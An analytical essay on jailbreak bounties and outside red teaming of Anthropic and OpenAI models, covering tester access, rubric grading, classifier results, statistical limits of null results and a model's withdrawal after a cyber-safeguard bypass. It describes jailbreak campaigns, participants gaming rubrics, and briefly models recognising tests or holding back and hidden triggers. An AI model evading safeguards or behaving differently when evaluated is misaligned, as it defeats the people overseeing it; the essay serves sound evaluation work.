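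Participants in the standing program mostly attack safeguards already in use, although Anthropic occasionally runs tests of classifiers it hopes to launch. They receive a free "model alias", a special model name that leads to the same model and classifiers as Anthropic's latest and most advanced product, and may use it only for authorized red teaming. Searching for a universal jailbreak can take many attempts, and participants who had to pay for each one might give up sooner.

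Applicants to OpenAI's biology bounties describe their experience, and those selected must have a ChatGPT account and sign an NDA. In the GPT-5 round, testers attacked a model that the public could already use. OpenAI's published terms for these bounties don't mention free use of the model, unreleased safeguards or a version with fewer protections.

They also don't explain what happens to an account that keeps asking about pathogens, though this affects what the bounty measures. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), OpenAI switched off its account bans while UK AISI attacked its biological safeguards. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. In ordinary use, OpenAI would probably have noticed the attacker and eventually banned the account.

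Testing with account bans switched off shows whether a jailbreak exists, while testing with bans in force comes closer to showing whether a real attacker could find one before getting caught. OpenAI presumably protects invited participants from bans in some way, since otherwise its best testers would keep losing their accounts.

### What developers usually withhold

OpenAI gives outside assessors public or production-ready models by default, and more access when an evaluation requires it. Bounty participants rarely get more than the default. The table lists the kinds of access they usually lack, the question each gap leaves open, and who has had that access.

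| Usually withheld | Question left open | Who has had it |
|---|---|---|
| A version without safeguards | Is the model unable to help, or does it only refuse? | UK AISI and OpenAI's panel of biology experts |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own data) | Could more training bring out a hidden ability or remove the refusals? | Some outside researchers, in earlier programs |
| Full reasoning traces | Did the model recognize the test or hold back? | METR and Apollo Research, since GPT-5 |
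| Details of the safeguards | Which layer stopped the attack, and would the others have stopped it? | UK AISI and its US counterpart |
| Weights and internal activations | Does the model have hidden aims or triggers that ordinary prompts don't reveal? | No outside evaluator of a closed model, as far as Charnock and colleagues could find in January 2026 |

A version without safeguards is the simplest of these forms of access to provide, because testers can use it through the same kind of interface. Without it, they can't tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to. Charnock and colleagues note that a released model's safeguards can hide the full extent of its abilities, and that limits on the number of requests may prevent testers from collecting enough results for reliable statistics.

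Access to fine-tuning matters most when customers can fine-tune the model too, or when the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), which lets anyone retrain it. A tester who can only write prompts cannot find out how easily further training would remove the model's refusals.

*Reasoning traces* are the notes a model writes while working toward an answer. They can show that the model recognized a test, as they did in Apollo's work on GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats information about its models' reasoning as proprietary, and its public Safety Bug Bounty covers outputs that expose it. An ordinary tester who extracted the hidden reasoning might therefore have a finding to report.

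Testers who know the details of the safeguards can work faster and attack one part at a time. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal guidance on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off selected protections so that the testers could examine the others separately. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. A bounty participant who gets blocked usually can't tell whether the system has five strong layers or one strong layer and four weak ones, which matters once someone finds a way past the strong one.

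A reasonable argument for keeping these details from bounty participants is that real attackers don't have them. OpenAI points out that some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder for malicious users to find. Participants with ordinary accounts are the right people to test whether an outsider could break the product today. However, attackers have more time than most tests allow, and a leaked document could give them the same details next year.

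### How much inside access helps

Internal access probably helps most when a model or its developer might be hiding something. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this. They trained small neural networks (*probes*) to do an auditor's job, and varied each probe's size, number of queries, and access to the target model's internals. If a probe with little access and many queries matched one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor could trade one resource for the other.

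The importance of internal access depended on the task. When testers estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, the number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than internal access. Access was decisive when they tried to detect a developer who cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input in place of its real response.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. The first layer of internal access improved detection the most, and extra queries and larger probes helped modestly. More access didn't always improve detection of types of lies that the probe hadn't been trained on.

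These experiments are quite different from an audit of a frontier model. The targets in the first two tasks were small classifiers that Goyal and colleagues had trained, and a better probe might have done more with the same resources. Other research they cite also has mixed results. In one exercise, a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, but a team with only API access did not. In another study, lie detectors with internal access were only slightly better than those without it.

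Still, the results suggest that a bounty is useful when more attempts can make up for a lack of access, as in the search for a jailbreak. It gets the developer a huge number of queries from skilled people. But more queries won't necessarily reveal whether the developer has given participants a different system from the product. Participants in Anthropic's program have to trust that the free alias leads to the same model and classifiers as the product. There is no reason to think it doesn't, but they have no obvious way to check.

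Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can fully replace another. Some flaws, such as a hidden trigger trained into a model, are very hard to find from the outside, even with the full training data and a description of the model's intended behavior. But they think deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. A tester who can see the probabilities behind each answer needs fewer repeated attempts to estimate how often a model will do something.

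### Why developers hold back

Giving testers more access creates risks and more work for developers. A tester could misuse a model without safeguards, and a leaked list of a classifier's weaknesses would help attackers. A competitor can even use the probabilities behind a model's answers to work out its size and parts of its design. Developers also need staff to prepare special versions of the model and supervise the testers who use them.

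Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this. They suggest temporary accounts, records of everything a tester opens, work on the developer's premises, and connections that let testers examine a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. These measures suit a small team from a known organization. They would be much harder to apply to a contest like Anthropic's in 2024, which had 183 participants, so it makes sense that bounties offer less access than evaluations by outside organizations. The limited access becomes a problem when a developer presents a bounty as a substitute for such an evaluation.

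Developers may also become more cautious. After incidents in outside cybersecurity evaluations of its models, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing. The review covers how it handles requests for internet access and lowered safeguards, how closely testers must isolate and monitor the model, and when they must stop. Those are sensible things to review, but outside testers could end up with less access just as the models become more capable.

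### How long testers get

Outside evaluators often have very little time to test a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues report that they had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and try familiar attacks, which often uncover only obvious problems. They usually can't design a new test, build the software a model needs to perform at its best, or repeat a test that went wrong. A clean result after a week is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the evaluators may have spent much of that week getting their tools to work.

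Extra time can affect what testers find. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with another weakness into an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI doesn't say how long the further analysis took, but a team with a deadline the next morning might well have recorded the flaws as harmless.

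Longer tests have drawbacks too. They can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the evaluators end up testing a different version from the one the public gets. Developers can address this by not tying the testing to a particular launch. UK AISI, for example, began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds.

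Bounties give testers a lot of time. The earliest participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round could have had up to three months, and Anthropic's standing program has no closing date. But most of this time comes after release, and participants fit the work around their jobs.

Hours measure effort better than days do, but they can also mislead. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on the biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Five evaluators each working a 40-hour week would total only 200 hours. But if they had access to a model without safeguards and to its reasoning traces, they might learn things about its abilities that the testers in OpenAI's campaigns could not, because those testers spent their hours attacking the safeguards.

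According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face break-in had only one external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. However capable the researchers were, an investigation this limited is a thin basis for understanding one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

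Governments don't always get access either. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described giving both institutes access at various stages of development. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 the company promised "designated government partners" expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities.

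On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners may use. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that British officials saw the reported decision to withhold access from UK AISI as part of a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. UK AISI could still find problems in a later review, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out, but it had lost the chance to examine the safeguards in time for Anthropic to change them before launch.

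## Who judges the submissions, and what the results show

A tester who believes they have found a universal jailbreak has to convince the developer. The published results of Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties therefore depend partly on how each company grades submissions.

### How the grading works

Suppose a cook claims to have got the barbecue sauce recipe out of the sauce company's assistant. To check, the company asks a version of the assistant without safeguards for the recipe several times and makes a list, called a *rubric*, of twelve details that commonly appear in its answers. If that version gives ten of the twelve details on average, and the company sets the passing mark at half of that, the cook's answer needs five details to pass.

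Anthropic graded its first classifier bounty, in 2024, in a similar way. It used a model without safeguards to answer the ten forbidden questions, built a rubric for each question from those answers, and had Claude compare the submissions with the rubrics. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the model without safeguards.

A rubric that counts details can pass an answer that doesn't reveal the secret. A general essay on barbecue sauces could pass a rubric for a secret sauce recipe by mentioning tomatoes, vinegar, sugar, salt and pepper. Anthropic found that the highest-scoring reports in its bounty had mostly succeeded this way, by covering the topics on the rubric without the specifics someone would need to do harm. Such a rubric can also fail an answer that reveals the secret ingredient, because the answer has only three details. Anthropic acknowledges both kinds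 of error.

The automatic grader also makes mistakes. In the February 2025 public demonstration, Anthropic found that Claude had refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions overall and 10 percent for one question. Rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for only 0.26 percent of all submissions, and most of the people affected tried again.

### Who has the last word

Under its current terms, Anthropic pays only for jailbreaks that it judges, by its "sole criteria and discretion", to reveal substantial harmful information. Its grading rubric is internal. Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's July 2026 announcement mentions a way to appeal.

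The hosting platform can do some of the judging. In the 2024 bounty, according to Anthropic, HackerOne's staff sorted the reports, ran Claude on them with the rubrics, and told participants which answers had passed. For most of the program, participants could then revise a report and submit it once more. If at least two answers passed, Anthropic retrieved the original exchanges from its own records and graded them again, to make sure they matched the report. HackerOne did much of the work but applied Anthropic's standard, so resubmitting a report didn't give participants an independent review.

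Anthropic's judgment affected the results of the public demonstration. Four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic decided that only one had used a universal jailbreak. It called another "borderline" because the entrant had supplied parts of one answer and had to change the technique substantially for some questions. According to HackerOne, the other two had used several separate jailbreaks. These decisions look reasonable, and Anthropic paid all four entrants anyway. Still, a slightly more generous reading would have put the number of universal jailbreaks at two instead of one.

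Some discretion is hard to avoid, because a purely mechanical rule would reward the essay on barbecue sauces. But a developer could keep judging ordinary submissions itself and send disputes about universal jailbreaks to a few outside biologists. Such disputes would probably be rare, so this wouldn't cost much.

### The first classifier bounty

Anthropic received 800 applications for the 2024 bounty and invited 405 people. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. The ten questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to the participants.

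Anthropic usually says that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the effort. Its mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. To get these figures, Anthropic divided its usage logs into blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each participant was active. It then chose the block length that best fit the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. Anthropic notes that people may overstate their hours in such surveys, so the more cautious figure of 3,000 seems better.

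Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 remained after the removal of those that didn't apply, attacked the wrong subject or had a newer version. The results depend on the passing mark:

- At half the unprotected model's detail, no report answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six.
- At the same level of detail as the unprotected model, no report answered more than five. The best participant answered six across all their reports combined.

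Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic didn't count this as a classifier failure, which is fair if the aim is to evaluate classifiers, but the distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker.

The finding of "no universal jailbreak" is also partly due to the requirement that a technique answer all ten questions. A technique that answered nine would have missed the top prize, even though Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak requires answers only to the "vast majority" of questions in a field. In later contests, Anthropic used the term "high-risk vulnerability" for any attack that answered more than five of eight questions at half detail. By that standard, some of the nine best reports from 2024 might have counted as serious findings, although Anthropic believes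 that many of the high scores came from gaming the rubric.

Anthropic also modeled, only as an illustration, what partial success would mean for an attacker attempting a long scientific process. Based on its best participant's results, it assumed a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. An attacker who needed detailed answers at all ten steps of a process would get them about 0.6 percent of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). The model treats the steps as independent, but a real attacker could retry a failed step or look up the answer elsewhere.

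More seriously, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and refusing that much would itself make a system harder to jailbreak. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But Anthropic tested that version with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 4.4 percent succeeded, compared with 86 percent when Claude had no classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human testing and the 0.38 figure therefore apply to two different systems.

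### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to get past classifiers that blocked information about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its chart shows the same number of people passing the first of the eight questions, so the participant count probably leaves out everyone who tried that question and failed.

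Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days and shared the $55,000 in prizes. If Anthropic had planned a five-day contest, it could have truthfully reported that hundreds of people had tried and none had found a universal jailbreak.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and closed the gaps those users found.

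### The next generation of classifiers

The classifiers of 2024 and early 2025 checked requests and answers separately, so an answer that looked harmless on its own could get through. In January 2026, Anthropic published results for three newer designs. The first, an *exchange classifier*, checks each answer together with its request. The second saves money by having a small classifier screen everything and pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The third, the production version, does the first screening with a probe of the model's internal calculations, which takes very little compute.

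Testers attacked all three and a version of the older design. They had eight questions. To count, an answer again needed half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Testers' requests | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 requests | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% |
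| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None in the bounty | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None | 0.050% |

The paper reports four universal jailbreaks against the older design, but Anthropic's shorter summary of this work mentions only one against its first-generation classifiers, a count that matches the public demonstration. The four came from tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the spring 2025 bounty, so some or all of them may date from that round.

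The most impressive change is the drop in refusals, from 44 percent of traffic with the 2024 prototype to 0.05 percent with the production version during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human testers also found no universal jailbreak for the same production version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

The evidence that the production version is harder to break than the earlier designs is weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the production version were as vulnerable as the older design, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 requests. Assuming each request has the same small chance of success, they would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage classifier, they would find only about 1.7 on average, and finding one or none would be ordinary.

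In the contests for the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their rubrics, and shifted the rewards toward more universal attacks. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the production version may be better than it appears in the comparison. The changes also make it hard to tell how much of any difference comes from the classifiers.

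In a footnote, Anthropic says that expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's participants had found none in 569,000 requests. Anthropic doesn't name the experts, though it thanks UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organization FAR.AI for attacking various versions of its classifiers. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the finding, which is the clearest evidence in the paper that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. It reports no similar success against the production version, but doesn't say whether the same experts tried.

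### What OpenAI has reported

When OpenAI announced its standing biology program in July 2026, it didn't say how many people had taken part in the three earlier rounds, how long they had worked or whether anyone had won.

Participants can't supply the missing information either, because OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 round covers their findings. Perhaps nobody answered more than one question, or perhaps several people collected prizes. The announcement is consistent with both, so readers can't conclude from it how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

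### What a null result supports

When a contest ends without a winner, the developer learns that success is rare and can use the length of the contest to put an upper limit on the success rate. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that they find none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*n* per hour.

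| Hours without a success | Upper bound on the rate | Successes this would allow in 100,000 more hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One per 333 hours | About 300 |
| 1,736 (Anthropic's production version) | One per 579 hours | About 173 |
| 3,000 (Anthropic's first bounty, cautious figure) | One per 1,000 hours | About 100 |
| 4,720 (the same bounty, mean estimate) | One per 1,573 hours | About 64 |

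Ten thousand people spending ten hours each would reach a hundred thousand hours, which is plausible for a product with many millions of users. Over that many hours, a 3,000-hour null result is consistent with up to roughly a hundred successes by the public. The true number could be much lower or even zero.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic's first two contests don't contradict each other. The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been equally vulnerable, there would still have been about a 44 percent chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours. The two contests alone can't establish that the prototype was stronger, though it may well have been, given how much it refused.

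### Why real attacks don't follow the formula

The formula treats every hour as equally likely to produce a jailbreak, regardless of who is working and what they already know. This assumption is wrong in several ways, most of which make the null result less reassuring.

Skill varies widely. Suppose that one person in 200 can break a system and everyone else has no chance. A random group of 183 people would contain nobody with the skill about 40 percent of the time, and extra hours from the others wouldn't help. Counting people can therefore be more informative than counting hours. If none of 183 people succeeds, the same method gives an upper bound of about 1.6 percent, or one person in 61, on the share of people with similar ability and effort who would succeed. The bound doesn't apply to a professional team with its own software, as the experts who broke the two-stage classifier showed.

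Many contestants also stop too early. The 183 people in the first bounty averaged about 16 hours each by the cautious estimate. In the later tests, universal jailbreaks against the older design took an average of 27 hours by the finders' own reports, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. Even thousands of hours of 16-hour attempts may never uncover an attack that takes one person 100 hours to develop. Anthropic points out that its participants got paid as soon as they obtained answers with half the unprotected model's detail, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack.

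Attackers learn as they go, so their later hours are more likely to produce a jailbreak than their earlier ones. The demonstration fits this pattern, with five days without a success followed by four successes, although Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have drawn in stronger competitors. Outside a contest, attackers can also share what they learn. Once someone posts a working jailbreak, the next person needs only a few minutes to use it, so the average time to discover one no longer matters much.

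Finally, safeguards change, so a bound from one version doesn't automatically apply to the next, which may have fewer flaws or new ones. A developer that spots an attack can also block it before many people copy it. Ordinary attackers lack the grader's feedback and risk losing their accounts. The contest's success rate may therefore be too high for a lone amateur, though it is probably too low for a skilled group.

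The formula is still useful for checking how much a null result could show under favorable assumptions. If a developer announces that nobody broke its model in 200 hours, the upper bound on the success rate is one per 67 hours, which is already so weak that there is little reason to debate the details of attacker skill.

### Does red teaming reassure more than it shows?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as an answer to every AI risk comes close to *security theater*, meaning precautions that make the public feel safer without making them much safer. They examined six red-teaming exercises, including OpenAI's on GPT-4 and Anthropic's on early Claude models, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what a report should contain.

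Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time went back to the same kinds of harm because those were easy to produce, so harder risks could go untested. Only three of the six exercises led to public examples of the harmful behavior, and none came with a full account of its cost. All six revealed problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues also noted that a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, while outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to make it happen.

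They found that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They objected to vague exercises, which can calm regulators without giving them anything to check.

Later writers have kept up the criticism. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's own testing, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta object that testers concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the people, software and institutions around it. They add that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless an organization tracks the problems, fixes them and checks the fixes.

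The complaint about vagueness applies much less to a well-run jailbreak contest. Anthropic stated the task, estimated the effort and fixed a rule for success. The system could fail in public, and in the demonstration it did. Such a contest is much better evidence than a statement that "experts red-teamed the model", which would be true whatever the experts found. Anthropic also published its total payout for the first bounty, $95,000, which is more information than Feffer and colleagues could find for most of their cases.

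The reply is weaker against Majumdar and colleagues, because even a rigorous contest about weapons covers only one kind of misuse. A precise result such as "3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" may make this easier to forget, because it sounds like a finding about the whole model.

### What a program should publish

Feffer and colleagues end up with a list of questions for anyone who runs a red-teaming exercise, covering the system, the testers, their resources and the results. For a jailbreak bounty, outsiders would need at least the following to judge what a result is worth:

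- the exact version of the model and safeguards, and any protections that were switched off
- the number of people invited and active, their experience, and the definition of "active"
- the total hours and requests, how the developer estimated them, and how much of the work the busiest testers did
- the number of questions, the level of detail required, and whether these rules changed after the start
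- the full spread of results, including partial successes and how often each question got an answer
- the number of rejected reports, the reasons, and the grader's error rate
- the share of ordinary requests that the same version refuses
- the reason the contest ended when it did
- any universal jailbreak that somebody found in the same system outside the contest

Anthropic published most of this for its 2024 bounty. It also reported that the hardest question got a passing answer in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. The most useful missing figure is the distribution of hours, since the 3,000 hours could have come from 183 people who each worked for a weekend, or mostly from ten specialists who worked for months while the rest soon gave up. OpenAI could publish the number of participants in each round, their hours and the number of questions they got the model to answer, and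 this would not help anyone attack the model.

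## What the results do to a release

A developer that learns of a flaw before a launch can fix it, restrict the product, delay the launch, or go ahead and watch for misuse. In red-teaming networks and jailbreak bounties, the developer makes this choice. In June 2026, however, the model Claude Fable 5 was taken off the market because the US government stepped in after hearing about a finding by outside researchers.

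### From a finding to a fix

Suppose a cook reports that the sauce company's assistant lists everything in the mustard when a customer mentions an allergy. The company first has to decide whether this is a fault. Its rules protect the recipes but don't mention allergies, so it writes a new rule that the assistant may name the allergens but no other ingredients. It retrains the assistant, writes a few hundred variations of the cook's question, and tests every later version with them. It may also mention the finding in the system card.

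OpenAI's process has the same steps. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the policies that staff apply to a finding draw on the rules for customers and the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. When testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, OpenAI had reason to treat this as a fault, because imitation could help with fraud and the assistant is supposed to keep its preset voice. The testers' data helped OpenAI develop safeguards, as well as tests that detect when the model departs from that voice. Because the testers had many voices and accents, OpenAI could also use the data to check how well GPT-4o performs with different speakers.

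OpenAI turned a few testers' findings about DALL·E 3 into a large automated test. Testers had found gaps in its protections against misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images. OpenAI chose some of these areas and had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers'. In DALL·E 3, a language model turns the user's request into instructions for the image generator, so OpenAI also used GPT-4 to check whether that language model refused each bad prompt or rewrote it into something acceptable.

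Repeatable tests are probably the most lasting result of a campaign, because they can catch the same flaw in a later model. They are less likely to catch a new kind of flaw. When GPT-4 both writes the prompts and judges the responses, both steps could miss a kind of harm that GPT-4 doesn't recognize.

Some findings lead to fixes before launch. Testers of DALL·E 2 found a type of prompt that got past its defenses against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defenses before it deployed the system. But the public learns of such fixes only if the developer describes them, and a finding that the developer rejected could easily go unreported. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer might disclose which version people tested and when, the testers' backgrounds, and some examples that influenced its decisions.

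### Testers have no say in the decision

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is safe, but say red teaming is still useful when the results are considered carefully. They don't mention giving testers a vote on the release, a veto, or a right to publish a reply in the system card. The bounties show no sign of such powers either, and neither company mentions a way to appeal a rejected submission.

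Developers have good reasons not to give every tester a veto. A chemist who has spent ten hours on one kind of question can't weigh the risks of the whole product, and with a hundred testers, somebody would probably object to every launch. A right of reply would be much easier to grant. The developer could give each group of testers half a page in the system card and promise to edit it only to remove dangerous details. It could still launch over their objections, but readers would know about them.

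Anthropic released Fable 5 before UK AISI, an outside evaluator, had finished testing it. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, UK AISI reported its findings in its own words and told the public that its testing was still under way.

### What Anthropic knew when it launched Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a cyberdefense program. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, usually answers instead.

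In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Participants spent most of those hours attacking a different model, though a reader would naturally assume they were attacking Fable 5. According to the system card, the figure comes from a public contest run with Gray Swan, in which participants attacked Opus 4.8 protected by safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Only a separate, private contest used Fable 5 itself.

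The hours are also a rough estimate. By June 5, the public contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed took "on the order of" 1,000 hours. That is about 36 seconds per attempt, so most were probably quick tries rather than carefully built attacks. Even if the estimate is right, 1,000 hours without a success would be compatible with a rate of one success every 333 hours, by the calculation used for the earlier contests.

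The system card describes several other tests of the cyber safeguards:

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions that sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task |
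| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One way to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser; jailbreaks on several simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5 percent of short tasks, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic deserves credit for listing the bounty's weaknesses. Participants couldn't send requests through an API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after the classifier blocked them. Anthropic's automated attacker could, and according to the system card, so could real attackers. The private contest was short, and its checks on participants also limited the number of attempts. The contest was so hard that Anthropic began paying participants by the hour to keep them interested.

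UK AISI's findings are the most worrying. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks that involve using tools, but they couldn't reliably get the model to finish one. UK AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing period was short and its staff had to adapt their methods.

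The launch post mentioned that UK AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic's statement there that outside organizations had found none applied only to long tasks. UK AISI may already have had a universal jailbreak for single questions, but the published findings don't establish how many kinds of question its jailbreak worked on.

### How the finding reached the government

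After the launch, the researcher publicly claimed a jailbreak, which Anthropic disputed. Kovacs reported that Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and also reviewed recent usage, finding no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. Someone could innocently mistake Opus 4.8's text for Fable 5's, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, though Anthropic tells users when this happens. Outsiders can't easily settle a dispute like this because Anthropic has the logs.

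A finding by researchers at Amazon had much larger consequences. While testing Fable 5 in the week of its launch, they found a way around its cyber safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did the same day. According to sources familiar with Amazon, he also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' models.

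Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. In these accounts, the finding reached the government through private calls from business leaders rather than through a bounty or the government's testing center, CAISI.

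Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

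Amazon's motives are unclear. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gives it a strong financial reason to keep quiet about a flaw. It also sells access to Claude through its cloud service and was one of the first Glasswing partners. These ties make it unlikely that Amazon simply wanted to hurt Anthropic, but they don't show that the flaw was serious. Jassy may not have expected his call to lead to export controls.

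The government's relationship with Anthropic probably mattered too. The two had already fought over military uses of Claude, and the administration had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Amazon finding triggered the order, but the same finding might not have led to one against a company on better terms with the White House.

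### Two readings of the bypass

Anthropic believes the bypass revealed nothing dangerous because other models could produce the same output. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

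Some outside support came from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who had worked on security at Microsoft. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic asked her to review Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask. In her own post, she urged the government to lift the controls so that defenders could use the models again. Her views call for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and she said in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026) that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

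Critics thought the safeguards had failed within days. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that the security company 0DIN had found that 11 already known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. That is a concern for a model with new defenses, though 91 had worked on Opus 4.8. The count also doesn't show how harmful the answers were.

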